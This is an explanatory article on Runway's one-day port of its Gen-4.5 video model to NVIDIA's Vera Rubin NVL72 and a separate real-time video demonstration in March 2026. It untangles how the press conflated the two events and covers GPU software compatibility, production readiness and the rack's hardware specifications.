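# Runway's Gen-4.5 on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 and the real-time video demonstration of March 2026

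## The port in January 2026 and the demonstration in March

Runway is an American company that develops AI models for generating video. In early 2026 it made two announcements involving Vera Rubin, a new generation of AI hardware from NVIDIA. On 5 January, Runway (2026) announced that it had moved its video model Gen-4.5 from NVIDIA's older Hopper chips to the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized computer, within a day. Getting an existing model to run correctly on different hardware is called a port. Runway gave no figure for how quickly Gen-4.5 generated video on the new machine.

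Runway and NVIDIA showed a new video model at GTC, NVIDIA's conference in San Jose, which ran from 16 to 19 March. The model had no name at the time, and Runway presented it as research, not as a product. According to New Atlas' *Instant, real-time video AI is now upon us, for better and worse*, the model produced its first high-definition frame less than 100 milliseconds after receiving a prompt.

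The January and March announcements concern different models, and only the March announcement included a figure for the delay. They don't support the common account that Runway moved Gen-4.5 to new chips in March and that the move made the model instant.

### Runway and Gen-4.5

Runway was founded in 2018, according to Stocktwits' *AI Startup Runway Outshines Industry Giants With Gen 4.5 Video AI*. Its customers include media companies, creative studios, brands and students. It released Gen-4.5 to everyone on a paid plan on 1 December 2025. A user types a description of a scene, waits, and receives a short clip.

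At launch, Runway (2025) reported that Gen-4.5 ranked first in the text-to-video ranking of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, with 1,247 Elo points. In such rankings, people compare two clips made from the same prompt and pick the better one, and the Elo system turns their votes into scores. Only the difference between scores is meaningful, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 percent of comparisons.

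That first place dates from December 2025. Runway still called Gen-4.5 the top-rated video model when it announced the port five weeks later, but the launch score doesn't show where the model ranks at the end of 2026. Rivals keep entering the ranking, and by September 2026 Runway had released newer systems of its own, including Solaris, according to Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026).

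Runway marketed the model on its quality. When it later extended Gen-4.5 to clips that start from a still image, it asked more than 1,000 people to tell real videos from generated ones. They were right 57.1 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, as Drew reported for The Information. Runway also listed flaws at launch: a door might open before anyone pressed the handle, a cup might vanish after something passed in front of it, and badly aimed kicks scored too often.

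Runway made a much smaller claim about speed, writing that Gen-4.5 was as fast as its predecessor, Gen-4. At launch, the model ran on NVIDIA's Hopper chips and on Blackwell, the generation between Hopper and Rubin.

### Why an ordinary video model shows nothing until the clip is finished

Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin are families of graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU performs thousands of simple calculations at the same time. NVIDIA first made GPUs for video games, but they also suit neural networks, because running a neural network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers. AI developers use GPUs for training, which means adjusting the numbers inside a model until its output is good. They also use them for inference, which means running the finished model to answer a request, such as generating the clip a user is waiting for.

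Gen-4.5 is a diffusion model, which means that it makes video by removing noise. To train such a model, engineers take real videos, mix random noise into them, and train a network to estimate what they mixed in. Runway's September article names a variant of this method, flow matching. In its simplest form the mixture is

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

where x₀ is the real video, ε is pure noise, and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network receives x_t, the value of t and a text description, and its job is to estimate ε − x₀, the direction that leads from the clean video towards the noise. To generate something new, the system starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes a small step in the opposite direction, then asks the network for a fresh estimate and steps again, until t reaches 0.

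A conventional model needs many denoising passes, each a run of the network that removes part of the noise. At the start, almost any video would fit the noise, so the network's first estimate is a kind of average of all the possible videos, and following it in a single step would produce a blur. Taking smaller steps allows the model to form the broad layout first and then the detail.

Models of this kind work on latent frames, which are compressed frames that each stand for one or more visible ones. Working on visible pixels would involve far too many values, since one second of full-HD video at 24 frames per second contains about 149 million colour values. When the noise is gone, a separate network, the decoder, turns the latent frames into visible frames.

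The wait is long because all the frames finish at the same time. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that a typical diffusion model removes noise from an entire video at once. On every pass, the network calculates each latent frame using all the others, including later ones, which helps keep a face or a room consistent throughout the clip. But every frame also stays partly noisy until the final pass is over, so the decoder has nothing clean to work on before then.

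Suppose, for illustration, that a clip takes 40 passes of half a second each, and decoding takes two seconds. The viewer sees nothing for 22 seconds and then gets the whole clip. A GPU twice as fast at everything would cut the wait to 11 seconds, but the first frame would still arrive together with the last.

To show a frame early, a model has to finish that frame before it makes the rest. An autoregressive video model does this by making video in order, with each new piece depending on those before it. Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026) makes the same distinction between the company's own products. It places Gen-4.5 among the tools that predict the whole output at once, and contrasts them with real-time models, which make video frame by frame while the user watches and responds.

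### What Runway announced in January

In its announcement of 5 January, Runway called Gen-4.5 the first video model to run on the Rubin platform and said the port took one day. It concluded from this that software written for older NVIDIA GPUs carries over well to the new ones, and that Rubin was ready for commercial video generation. Both claims are about compatibility. The announcement gave little technical detail, and Runway published no clip generation times from before or after the port, or any other comparison.

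Runway used the term "real-time" in two places in the announcement. It wrote that the Rubin platform accelerates real-time, long and high-fidelity video generation, which describes NVIDIA's hardware. It also applied the term to GWM-1, its family of world models, which are AI systems that simulate an environment and what happens in it next. Runway presented GWM-1 as the kind of workload that Rubin would suit, but described the one-day port as covering only Gen-4.5.

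Some evidence on speed comes from the journalist Jon Fortt's interview with Runway's co-founder and chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela. According to Fortt's AI-assisted summary, *Cris Valenzuela*, early tests of Gen-4.5 on Vera Rubin show "meaningful" gains in inference speed and a need for less hardware. This is plausible, since a newer and more powerful GPU should run the same model faster. But the summary gives no figures and doesn't identify the older system used for comparison, so the speed gain could be 50 percent or tenfold. According to the summary, Valenzuela emphasized longer clips and the cost of making them. It doesn't mention instant response.

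### What Runway and NVIDIA showed in March

The fullest account of Runway's March statement is in the Creators Toolbox newsletter *Runway announces "Real-Time Video Model"*. Runway called the model a research preview developed with NVIDIA. The model generated HD video with a time to first frame, the delay between a request and the first frame, of under 0.1 seconds. Runway said it was continuing to design its models alongside NVIDIA's hardware. It did not announce a price or release date.

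Creators Toolbox describes the March model as "built to run on" Vera Rubin. If that is accurate, the model differs from Gen-4.5, which Runway had finished and sold on older GPUs before porting it to Vera Rubin. The newsletter doesn't explain how Runway trained the March model, how large it is, or whether it is related to Gen-4.5. New Atlas, which credits Runway as its source, doesn't mention Gen-4.5 either.

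New Atlas gave more detail about the hardware than Creators Toolbox. It described the machine behind the demonstration as a system with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs (general-purpose processors), which matches a full NVL72 rack. It did not say how many of the 72 GPUs the model used.

The exact day of the demonstration is a little uncertain. New Atlas wrote that it happened "yesterday". AI Productivity's *Runway and Nvidia Demo Real-Time AI Video Generation Under 100ms* gives 18 March, the third day of the conference. This is weak evidence because both outlets misspell NVIDIA's Vera processor as "Vero", so one probably copied from the other, or both from the same text. NVIDIA's rolling coverage, NVIDIA (2026), confirms that the conference was still going on 19 March, so the 18th is at least possible.

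Pictures from the demonstration show a dark-haired woman who moves as somebody types directions. PetaPixel's *This AI Model Creates Video in Real Time* reported that she acted out the prompts within milliseconds. Citing Interesting Engineering, it added that the model streams frames continuously, somewhat as a game engine does, and that generated characters still tend to drift from their original appearance the longer the generation continues. Continuous streaming fits a model that makes frames in order and is hard to reconcile with one that denoises a whole clip together. This is the best public clue to how the March model differs from the Gen-4.5 that Runway's customers were using.

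### How the two events became one story

The confusion began before March. In January, the technology site TestingCatalog described Gen-4.5 as "designed for real-time, high-fidelity video generation" in *Runway launches Gen-4.5 and GWM-1 models on NVIDIA Rubin*. Runway had used nearly the same phrase to describe the Rubin platform, not the model. TestingCatalog also reported that Runway had deployed GWM-1 on the new rack along with Gen-4.5, which goes beyond the port Runway had described. Readers who relied on this coverage would have expected the next real-time demonstration on Vera Rubin to use Gen-4.5.

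On 20 March, a day after GTC closed, RCTV's *AI Video Weekly Roundup* (2026) correctly reported the demonstration as a research preview of a new model, but presented the port as news from that week. It reported, as a "previously unannounced detail" from the same preview, that Runway was running Gen-4.5 on Vera Rubin ahead of the model's public release. Runway had announced the port ten weeks earlier, and customers had been using Gen-4.5 since December. RCTV also inferred that Runway's next commercial model would be designed around Vera Rubin from the start rather than ported to it later, and told readers to watch for the launch of Gen-4.5. The inference was wrong for Gen-4.5, which Runway had built and released on older GPUs before porting it.

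PhotoWorkout's *Runway and NVIDIA Demonstrate AI Video Generation in Real Time*, from late March, mixes the events more subtly. It distinguishes the models and lists separate speeds for them, with under 100 milliseconds to the first frame for the new model and several seconds per clip for Gen-4.5. But it illustrates the March demonstration with remarks by Valenzuela and by Richard Kerris, NVIDIA's vice president for media and entertainment, that come word for word from the January announcement, where Valenzuela was talking about GWM-1. The article also takes the one-day port as a sign that the infrastructure for selling the real-time model was already in place. That is a large inference, because the port involved a different model, which doesn't have to generate video fast enough for a live viewer.

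The Runway AI Summit took place in New York on 31 March, according to KPF's *Andy Christoforou Featured as Panelist at Runway AI Summit 2026* (2026). Kerris gave a 23-minute talk there, which Runway (2026) lists as *How Next-Generation Computing Infrastructure is Driving the Future of Creativity*. Runway later published an article based on the talk, *At Nvidia, the Story Is Becoming the Interface*, in which Kerris recalls that Runway needed only a day to get its "4.5 software" running on the new platform and that the results amazed NVIDIA. He calls this a milestone for real-time generative AI but gives no latency for Gen-4.5.

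The article's next paragraph, which is Runway's own text and not a quotation from Kerris, does more to conflate the port and the demonstration. Runway wrote that three months earlier Gen-4.5 generated scenes in minutes, while "the new model", accelerated by Vera Rubin, generates them instantly. "The new model" more naturally refers to the March model, since the sentence contrasts it with Gen-4.5 and the dates fit, but it is easy to read as Gen-4.5 on new chips because it comes straight after the story of the one-day port. If Runway meant the March model, both the model and the hardware changed between the "minutes" and the "instantly", and Runway named only the hardware as the cause.

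The starting point of "minutes" is also imprecise. PhotoWorkout gave a figure of several seconds per clip for Gen-4.5, and in September Runway put the usual wait for generated video at "a few seconds or minutes". Clip length, resolution and the queue for a GPU could all explain the range. These figures are times for a finished clip, while the March figure is the time for one frame.

In a newsletter's list of highlights from the summit, jerrodlew (2026) reported that "Gen 4.5 with Nvidia" now generates video in under 100 milliseconds from a prompt. This combines the model name from the January port with the figure from the March demonstration. The figure is the delay before the first frame, not the time needed to generate a video.

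The name may be partly accurate. In a September 2026 article, Runway explained that it makes its real-time models by further training base models "such as Gen-4.5" to produce frames in order, with only a few denoising passes for each. The March model could well have been made from Gen-4.5 in this way, but Runway didn't confirm that in the article, and the reports from March don't mention it.

Runway had already built a model, GWM-1, on Gen-4.5 before the March demonstration. *Introducing GWM-1* (2025), dated 11 December 2025, describes it as an autoregressive model that generates frame by frame and runs in real time. Runway published this more than three weeks before it announced the port to Vera Rubin.

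## Moving a model to new GPUs in one day

When a company says it has ported a model to a new machine, it may mean only that the model runs there and gives correct output. It may also mean that the model runs fast, or that the company could serve paying customers from that machine. An engineer can sometimes get correct output in an afternoon, but getting full speed from a new GPU tends to take months, and a service has to run for a while before anyone knows it is reliable.

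Runway got Gen-4.5 running on Vera Rubin in one day, but it probably could not have moved its customers there, given the state of the platform's software in January.

### The software between a model and a GPU

A trained model is mostly a large file of numbers, called weights, which don't depend on the chip. Runway could copy Gen-4.5's weights unchanged from a Hopper server to a Vera Rubin rack. The software that calculates with the weights does depend on the chip, and it comes in layers.

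AI engineers usually describe a model in PyTorch, a free framework for building neural networks. A line of PyTorch code might multiply two matrices, or grids of numbers, without specifying how a particular GPU should do it. For that, PyTorch calls a library. NVIDIA supplies cuBLAS for multiplying matrices, cuDNN for other common neural-network operations, and NCCL for moving data between GPUs. Where no library works well, engineers write their own GPU code or generate it with a compiler such as OpenAI's Triton.

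Whichever route the work takes, it ultimately runs as kernels, small programs that a GPU runs in thousands of copies at once. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for writing and running them. A video model launches kernels many thousands of times to make one clip, and one kernel that doesn't work on the new chip can stop the process or spoil the result.

The layers also depend on each other. PyTorch dropped Volta, NVIDIA's 2017 GPU generation, from some of its builds because newer versions of cuDNN no longer supported it, according to the project's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*. The newest generation listed for that release is Blackwell, so anyone who wanted to run that release on Rubin would have needed a special build or had to rely on Rubin's ability to run code made for Blackwell.

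### Which code carries over to a new generation

As NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains, the CUDA compiler first translates a kernel into PTX, an instruction language for a generic NVIDIA GPU. It can then translate the PTX into machine code for a specific chip. A finished program can contain both, and often contains machine code for several chips.

NVIDIA gives each GPU design a number, its compute capability. Hopper is 9.0, the Blackwell chips for data centres are 10.0 and 10.3, and Rubin is 10.7. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Compatibility Guide* (2026), ordinary machine code compiled for one design also runs on designs with the same number before the point and an equal or higher number after it. Machine code for Hopper therefore doesn't run on Blackwell or Rubin, but machine code for Blackwell 10.0 runs on Rubin.

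Ordinary PTX is more portable because it works on any later GPU. When a program launches a kernel, CUDA looks for machine code that fits the chip. If it finds none, the driver (the software that controls the GPU) compiles the PTX into machine code. This delays the first launch, but the driver stores the result, so later launches usually avoid the delay.

NVIDIA says this design is meant to let new GPUs run programs written for older ones without modification. The exceptions began with Hopper, which introduced instructions that NVIDIA guarantees only for that architecture. Most of them control the Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices. Programmers who use these instructions have to compile specifically for Hopper, and neither the resulting PTX nor the machine code will run on later chips. With Blackwell, NVIDIA added a less restrictive option, family-specific code, which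 runs on later chips whose compute capability has the same number before the decimal point.

| Form of the compiled kernel | Hopper version on Rubin | Blackwell (10.0) version on Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PTX | Runs after the driver compiles it | Runs after the driver compiles it |
| Ordinary machine code | Doesn't run | Runs |
| Family-specific code | Doesn't exist for Hopper | Runs |
| Code for one exact design | Doesn't run | Doesn't run without recompiling |

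The exception matters because a video model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and engineers use the newest Tensor Core instructions to do this quickly. As a result, the kernels that most affect speed often don't carry over.

The difficulty also varies by GPU generation. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that moving from Hopper to Blackwell meant rewriting such kernels from scratch. Rubin can run the Blackwell kernels in the important libraries, though engineers still have to tune or rewrite them to reach top speed.

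Many libraries include a slower, more general version of a kernel for chips that can't run the fast one. The model then runs on the new GPU, but inefficiently. In a PyTorch forum thread, *DGX Spark GB10 Cuda 13.0 Python 3.12 SM_121*, a user reported that a video generator took 10 seconds per step on the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with a Blackwell chip, and between 9 and 20 seconds on the user's older laptop GPU. The user guessed that the new chip was running in a compatibility mode. The DGX Spark is far weaker than a data-centre GPU, but the case shows that a model can run on a newer chip without getting much faster.

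### What a one-day port involves

Runway's announcement doesn't describe the day's work. NVIDIA's compatibility guidance and ordinary engineering practice suggest roughly this order:

1. Get the machine itself working. A rack needs firmware, an operating system and a driver that recognises the new GPU. NVIDIA would almost certainly have had to supply these in January. Even its later public preview of CUDA for Rubin left out drivers, firmware and system images, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes*.
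2. Install the software that runs on the CPUs. NVIDIA's Vera CPU uses the Arm instruction set, while many Hopper servers have Intel or AMD processors with a different one. PTX only solves the problem for GPU code, so engineers coming from such servers need Arm versions of everything else.
3. Check that the kernels contain code the new GPU can use. NVIDIA documents a setting that forces CUDA to ignore a program's machine code and compile its PTX instead. If the program then fails, PTX is missing somewhere. Engineers can run this check on their old GPUs before the new ones arrive.
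4. Recompile the company's own kernels for the new chip, and replace any that work only on Hopper with a Blackwell version or a slower general one.
5. Load the weights and generate a short clip, preferably on one GPU, where there are fewer things to go wrong.
6. Compare the clip with one made on the old hardware from the same prompt and the same starting noise.
7. If the model needs several GPUs, test the communication between them. Then measure the speed.

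The comparison in step 6 is hard because the two clips aren't expected to match exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different chips may add the same products in a different order, which can slightly change the result. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.5* release notes mention that matrix multiplications don't give bit-identical results across GPU designs. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because a diffusion model feeds the result of each denoising pass into the next. Engineers therefore check that the intermediate numbers agree within a tolerance, then watch the clips to see whether the quality has dropped.

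A problem may not produce an error message. NVIDIA demonstrates this with a small test program that contains no code its GPU can run. The program prints the GPU's name and "End Program" as usual, but the kernel's greeting is missing because the kernel never launched. No error appears because the program wasn't written to check for a failed launch.

Faults in NVIDIA's own software can also produce wrong numbers without a crash. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 2* fixed two such bugs that it called critical. One had been in the compiler since CUDA 12.8, the release that added Blackwell support, so it was in the public toolkit when Runway did its port. The other affected NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit number format, which trades precision for speed and lower memory use. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* notes list two more NVFP4 bugs, already fixed, that could give wrong results on Rubin, and an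 open bug that affects a type of grouped matrix multiplication on both Blackwell and Rubin. There is no sign that any of these bugs affected Gen-4.5, but a few good-looking clips on the first day wouldn't rule out faults that appear only with certain matrix sizes or settings.

None of the steps involves retraining the model. A competent team with a working rack and suitable kernels could plausibly finish them in a day. Kerris's phrase for the port, "up in a day", fits the engineering term "bring-up", the stage of getting a new system to work at all.

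### Was the compatibility seamless?

Runway wrote that the port demonstrated "seamless backward compatibility". Valenzuela also credited backward compatibility for the one-day move, according to Fortt's summary of their interview.

This fits NVIDIA's rules whether Runway moved its code across two generations, from Hopper to Vera Rubin, or started the day with kernels that Rubin could run unchanged. The second is possible because Gen-4.5 had also run on Blackwell since its launch, and Runway had worked extensively with NVIDIA to optimise it. If Runway's Blackwell machines were NVIDIA's rack systems, which also have Arm CPUs, it would already have had the right CPU software too.

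In that case, Runway had already done the difficult part, moving from Hopper to Blackwell, before the one-day port began. The port would mainly be evidence that Rubin is similar to Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues also describe the change from Blackwell to Rubin as relatively small in the chip's internal design.

If Runway started from its Hopper code, the result is a more impressive test of compatibility but less promising for speed. Ordinary PTX would have carried over, but kernels that depended on Hopper's special instructions would not, and Runway would have needed to replace them with kernels from NVIDIA's libraries or slower general versions. It seems more likely to me that Runway started from its Blackwell code, because that code existed and Runway had no reason to avoid it.

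The London startup Ineffable Intelligence also reported a fast start. In a statement NVIDIA published in July, co-founder Lasse Espeholt said the company was "up and running almost immediately" on Google Cloud's first Vera Rubin machines, and he praised the support from NVIDIA and Google. Ineffable trains AI systems in simulations rather than generating video, so the easy start doesn't seem to depend on anything special about Gen-4.5. But Espeholt, like Valenzuela, was speaking as a partner with early access to the hardware.

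Neither Runway nor NVIDIA disclosed several details that would help in judging the port:

- The number of GPUs. The rack has 72, but running the model on one of them would be enough to say that it runs on the rack. Such a test would show nothing about communication between GPUs.
- The number format. Keeping the format used on Hopper would make correct output easier to achieve, but would leave Rubin's fast 4-bit arithmetic unused. Switching to NVFP4 would require careful checks of picture quality.
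- The speed. Valenzuela's "meaningful" gains could come from the new chip's greater power even if nobody had tuned the kernels for it.
- The help from NVIDIA. Runway later described itself as NVIDIA's major partner at the Vera Rubin launch, so NVIDIA had a strong reason to make the port succeed. If its engineers spent weeks preparing the rack and software, that time probably isn't part of the "single day".

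The port is good evidence that existing video software can run on Rubin with little work. Calling it "seamless" overstates the evidence, because nobody outside the two companies knows how much code Runway had to change or how much preparation came first.

### Was Vera Rubin ready for production?

Runway also concluded that the port confirmed "Rubin's readiness for production video generation workloads at scale". Part of this claim is reasonable. Gen-4.5 was a commercial model with paying users, so it was a more demanding test than a small demonstration program. Running a large video model is also a good way to find some of a chip's serious defects.

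But a one-day port can't test everything needed for readiness at scale. The service has to run for weeks, with many users sending requests at once, and recover when a GPU or cable fails. The company needs enough racks to meet demand and has to know what each clip costs to make. It also needs software that NVIDIA supports with bug fixes.

NVIDIA released its Rubin software to the public months after Runway's announcement. *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* describes the Rubin support as a preview that would let developers "begin porting applications" before general availability. On 23 July, Ibarra and colleagues described this release as recent and said it was the first public release of the Rubin software. By then NVIDIA had also submitted Rubin code to PyTorch and Triton. Runway must therefore have worked in January with software that NVIDIA hadn't released to the public, or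 with code made for earlier GPUs running on an unreleased driver.

In the same July article, Ibarra and colleagues described Vera Rubin as "still in the early bringup stage" when discussing the first performance results from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computers. CoreWeave used a Dell engineering sample, a pre-production rack with no network linking it to other racks. NVIDIA called CoreWeave the first AI cloud to bring up and validate the system, and said this followed "months of co-engineering work".

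Runway's one-day move is consistent with the months CoreWeave needed. CoreWeave had to validate a new computer as well as run a model on it, while Runway probably worked on a rack that NVIDIA had already prepared. CoreWeave's experience is the better guide to what production use requires. If CoreWeave was still testing on an engineering sample in July, the rack Runway used in January was almost certainly pre-production too.

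The performance software was also immature. Rubin has more shared memory, the small, fast workspace inside a GPU, but the extra space is off by default. A Blackwell kernel moved over unchanged still gets 228 kibibytes, while one adapted for Rubin can use 328. Another Rubin feature speeds up calculations by skipping half of certain intermediate values. SemiAnalysis found no sign that CoreWeave had used it and described it as still lacking tuned kernels. Tuning for one GPU generation can also slow code down on the next. Runway found that one optimisation saved time on a Hopper GPU but added time on a Blackwell one.

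Blackwell's history suggests how much speed later software work can add. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with the GB200 NVL72, an earlier Blackwell rack, running the language model DeepSeek R1 at 200 tokens (pieces of text) per second for each user. Rubin's cost per token was about a fifth of the older rack's with 2025 software, and about a third of it with July 2026 software. If both comparisons are sound, a year of software work cut the GB200's cost per token by roughly 40 percent. Part of the difference may come from the change in data source, since CoreWeave supplied the 2025 baseline and SemiAnalysis the newer one. Early speeds on a new GPU usually change as its software improves, but the percentage may not transfer to Gen-4.5 because video models use a GPU differently.

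Vera Rubin reached customers during 2026. In its July updates, NVIDIA wrote that production was ramping up and that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Some of these companies were just starting. Nebius had just received its first system and was testing all the hardware and software before its own customers used it.

On 4 November, NVIDIA (2026) released CUDA 13.5 and moved Vera Rubin support from early access to general availability, calling it "ready for enterprise production". By NVIDIA's labels, the software reached production status ten months after Runway announced that its port had confirmed Rubin's readiness. The release also fixed a fault that caused occasional illegal memory accesses on Blackwell and newer GPUs, and developers had to recompile affected kernels to get the fix.

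By then, Vera Rubin had brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That is almost a fifth of NVIDIA's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter. Runway was right that Rubin would become a commercial platform, but in January the company had shown only that one of its models could run on it.

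## The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack and its 2.3-kilowatt GPUs

The Vera Rubin NVL72 holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in one rack, with links fast enough for all the GPUs to work on the same task. News coverage often cites 50 petaflops of computing speed and 2.3 kilowatts of power for each GPU. Both figures are maximum ratings, and a GPU running a video model may not reach either.

### The Rubin GPU

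A Rubin GPU consists of two pieces of silicon, each about as large as chipmaking machines can print, and eight stacks of memory. In *Vera Rubin*, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) attribute its speedup over Blackwell to three changes. NVIDIA increased the number of processing units from 160 to 224, doubled the width of their Tensor Cores for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, and raised the clock from 1.90 to 2.38 gigahertz. Together these make the GPU about 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell at multiplying matrices in those formats (1.4 × 2 × 1.25). The Tensor Cores are no wider for 16-bit numbers, so it is only about 1.6 times as fast with those.

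Each GPU has 288 GB of HBM4, a fast type of memory that sits next to the processor. NVIDIA currently specifies a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s), the maximum rate at which the GPU can move data to or from this memory.

Older articles usually give the Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s. NVIDIA first advertised 13 TB/s in 2025, then raised the target to 22 to catch up with AMD. Chu and colleagues reported in February 2026 that memory suppliers were struggling to meet that target, and expected the first chips to reach about 20 TB/s. In October, NVIDIA lowered the figure to 19.2 TB/s and cut the speed of the links between GPUs from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. The GPU's rated AI computing speeds stayed the same, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026).

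Amir (2026) presented the cuts as forced in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. NVIDIA said the earlier numbers were preliminary targets and the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). The suppliers' trouble is a likely reason for the memory cut, but it wouldn't explain the slower links. Runway's port and the March demonstration happened while the higher targets were still official, and neither company published the memory speed of the machines used.

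### What "50 petaflops" means

One petaflops is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second. A GPU's rating in petaflops depends heavily on the number format, because a chip can process more numbers at once if each uses fewer bits.

AI developers often train models in BF16, a 16-bit format. FP8 uses 8 bits, which halves the memory a model needs but rounds its numbers more coarsely. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, each 4-bit number can have only eight values, ignoring its sign: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

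NVFP4 makes such a short list usable by giving each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale. If the largest number in a group is 0.9, the scale could be 0.15, since 6 × 0.15 = 0.9. A weight of 0.5 in the same group would become 3 × 0.15 = 0.45, the nearest value available. A group of smaller weights would get a smaller scale and so finer steps. The shared scale adds half a bit per number, so a model with 30 billion weights would take 60 GB in BF16, 30 GB in FP8 and about 17 GB in NVFP4.

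NVIDIA's 50-petaflop rating is for NVFP4 with sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications. The dense ratings, which assume the chip does every multiplication, are 35 petaflops in NVFP4 and 17.5 in FP8, so the advertised number is almost three times the dense FP8 rate.

In February 2026, Chu and colleagues understood the shortcut as a way to skip values that were already zero, which would leave the result unchanged. They added that many engineers doubted it would work well. By July, Ibarra and colleagues were describing a chip that keeps two of the values in each group of four intermediate values and sets the other two to zero. They pointed out that this might reduce accuracy.

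NVIDIA later presented evidence on this at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the company showed a portrait made by the image model Qwen-Image in dense BF16 next to a version made in sparse NVFP4. The two looked essentially identical, though the reporter noted that this was a single handpicked example. It was also a still image, and small errors that nobody would notice in one picture can cause flicker in a video if they change from frame to frame. The dense ratings are therefore a safer basis for estimating a video model's speed.

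The table compares Rubin with its two predecessors. The Rubin ratings are NVIDIA's, except for power, which comes from Chu and colleagues. The B200 is the Blackwell GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 racks. Its speeds follow from Chu and colleagues' comparisons, while its memory size and power come from Andy Sun's personal web page. The H100 is the best-known Hopper GPU, and its figures are NVIDIA's standard ratings for the SXM version used in large AI servers.

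| Rating per GPU | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 192 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Dense BF16 (petaflops) | 0.99 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Dense FP8 (petaflops) | 1.98 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Dense NVFP4 (petaflops) | No hardware support | 10 | 35 |
| NVLink, both directions together (TB/s) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Maximum thermal design power (kW) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

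The speed-up available to Gen-4.5 depends on its undisclosed number format. Rubin's arithmetic rate is 4 times the H100's if the model stays in BF16, and almost 9 times if it stays in FP8. Switching from FP8 on the H100 to dense NVFP4 on Rubin would make the rate almost 18 times as high, but part of that gain would come from the change in number format rather than from the new hardware.

### From one GPU to a full rack

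NVIDIA mounts two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU on each circuit board. Each tray holds two boards, and 18 of these trays give the rack 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The GPUs have a total of 20.7 TB of HBM4.

Each Vera CPU has 88 cores and its own slower memory of up to 1.5 TB. In a live video system, the CPUs would typically handle tasks such as receiving the user's typed directions and launching kernels on the GPUs, while the GPUs do nearly all the calculation.

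NVLink, NVIDIA's system for connecting GPUs, joins all 72 GPUs through 36 switch chips in nine further trays. Copper cables at the back of the rack carry the signals. Blackwell racks already have about 5,000 of these cables. To double the bandwidth without adding more, NVIDIA sends signals in both directions over the same pair of wires at once. The circuit at each end subtracts its own signal from the mixture on the wires to recover the signal from the other end. This requires very precise calibration, and a slight timing error can break the link.

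The number of GPUs connected by NVLink matters as well as the speed of the connection. Hopper servers usually connect eight GPUs this way, and communication beyond those eight uses a slower network. In the NVL72, a model could use 16 or 32 GPUs that communicate entirely over NVLink.

Liquid cools everything in the compute trays, which have no fans. In the earlier GB200 rack, liquid removed about 85 percent of the heat from its compute trays and air removed the rest. The metal bar that distributes electricity through the new rack also needs liquid cooling because it must carry more than 5,000 amps.

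The coolant can enter at 45 °C. Outdoor air is cooler than this in most places, so a data centre can often get rid of the heat with simple outdoor radiators, without refrigeration. NVIDIA has promoted this heavily, but Chu and colleagues think it continues an existing trend, since some Blackwell systems already accept water above 40 °C.

Chu and colleagues expect a maximum outlet temperature of 65 °C and put the rack's highest power rating at 220 kW. Removing that much heat with water at those temperatures would take a flow of about 160 litres per minute.

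### Which specifications matter for live video

A GPU has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. If it does few calculations with each number, the Tensor Cores are idle most of the time, and faster memory helps more than faster arithmetic. In dense FP8, memory limits Rubin's speed until a workload does about 910 operations per byte fetched (17.5 petaflops divided by 19.2 TB/s). Above that ratio, arithmetic is the limit.

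Large language models often fall far below the balance point because they generate text one token at a time. When a model serves a single user, the GPU has to read the weights needed for every new token, and it does only two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. In FP8 a weight is one byte, so the ratio is about two operations per byte. Companies raise it by serving many users together, but the GPU still has to read each user's KV cache, the stored results from earlier in the conversation. Memory bandwidth is therefore one of the most important specifications for chatbots.

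A video model processes one or more whole latent frames at once. If a latent frame has 1,500 positions, the GPU reads each weight once and applies it to all 1,500, which gives about 3,000 operations per byte in FP8. For a model that generates clips by processing 30 latent frames together, the ratio would be about 90,000. Both ratios are above the balance point, so the arithmetic rate matters most, though a model that makes one latent frame at a time has much less margin.

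Memory bandwidth still affects video generation. Between the large matrix multiplications, a model performs many simple operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that use each value only once or twice. The technical blog post *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) lists both these operations and work with a large KV cache among those that gain from faster memory. An autoregressive video model may keep such a cache for its earlier frames.

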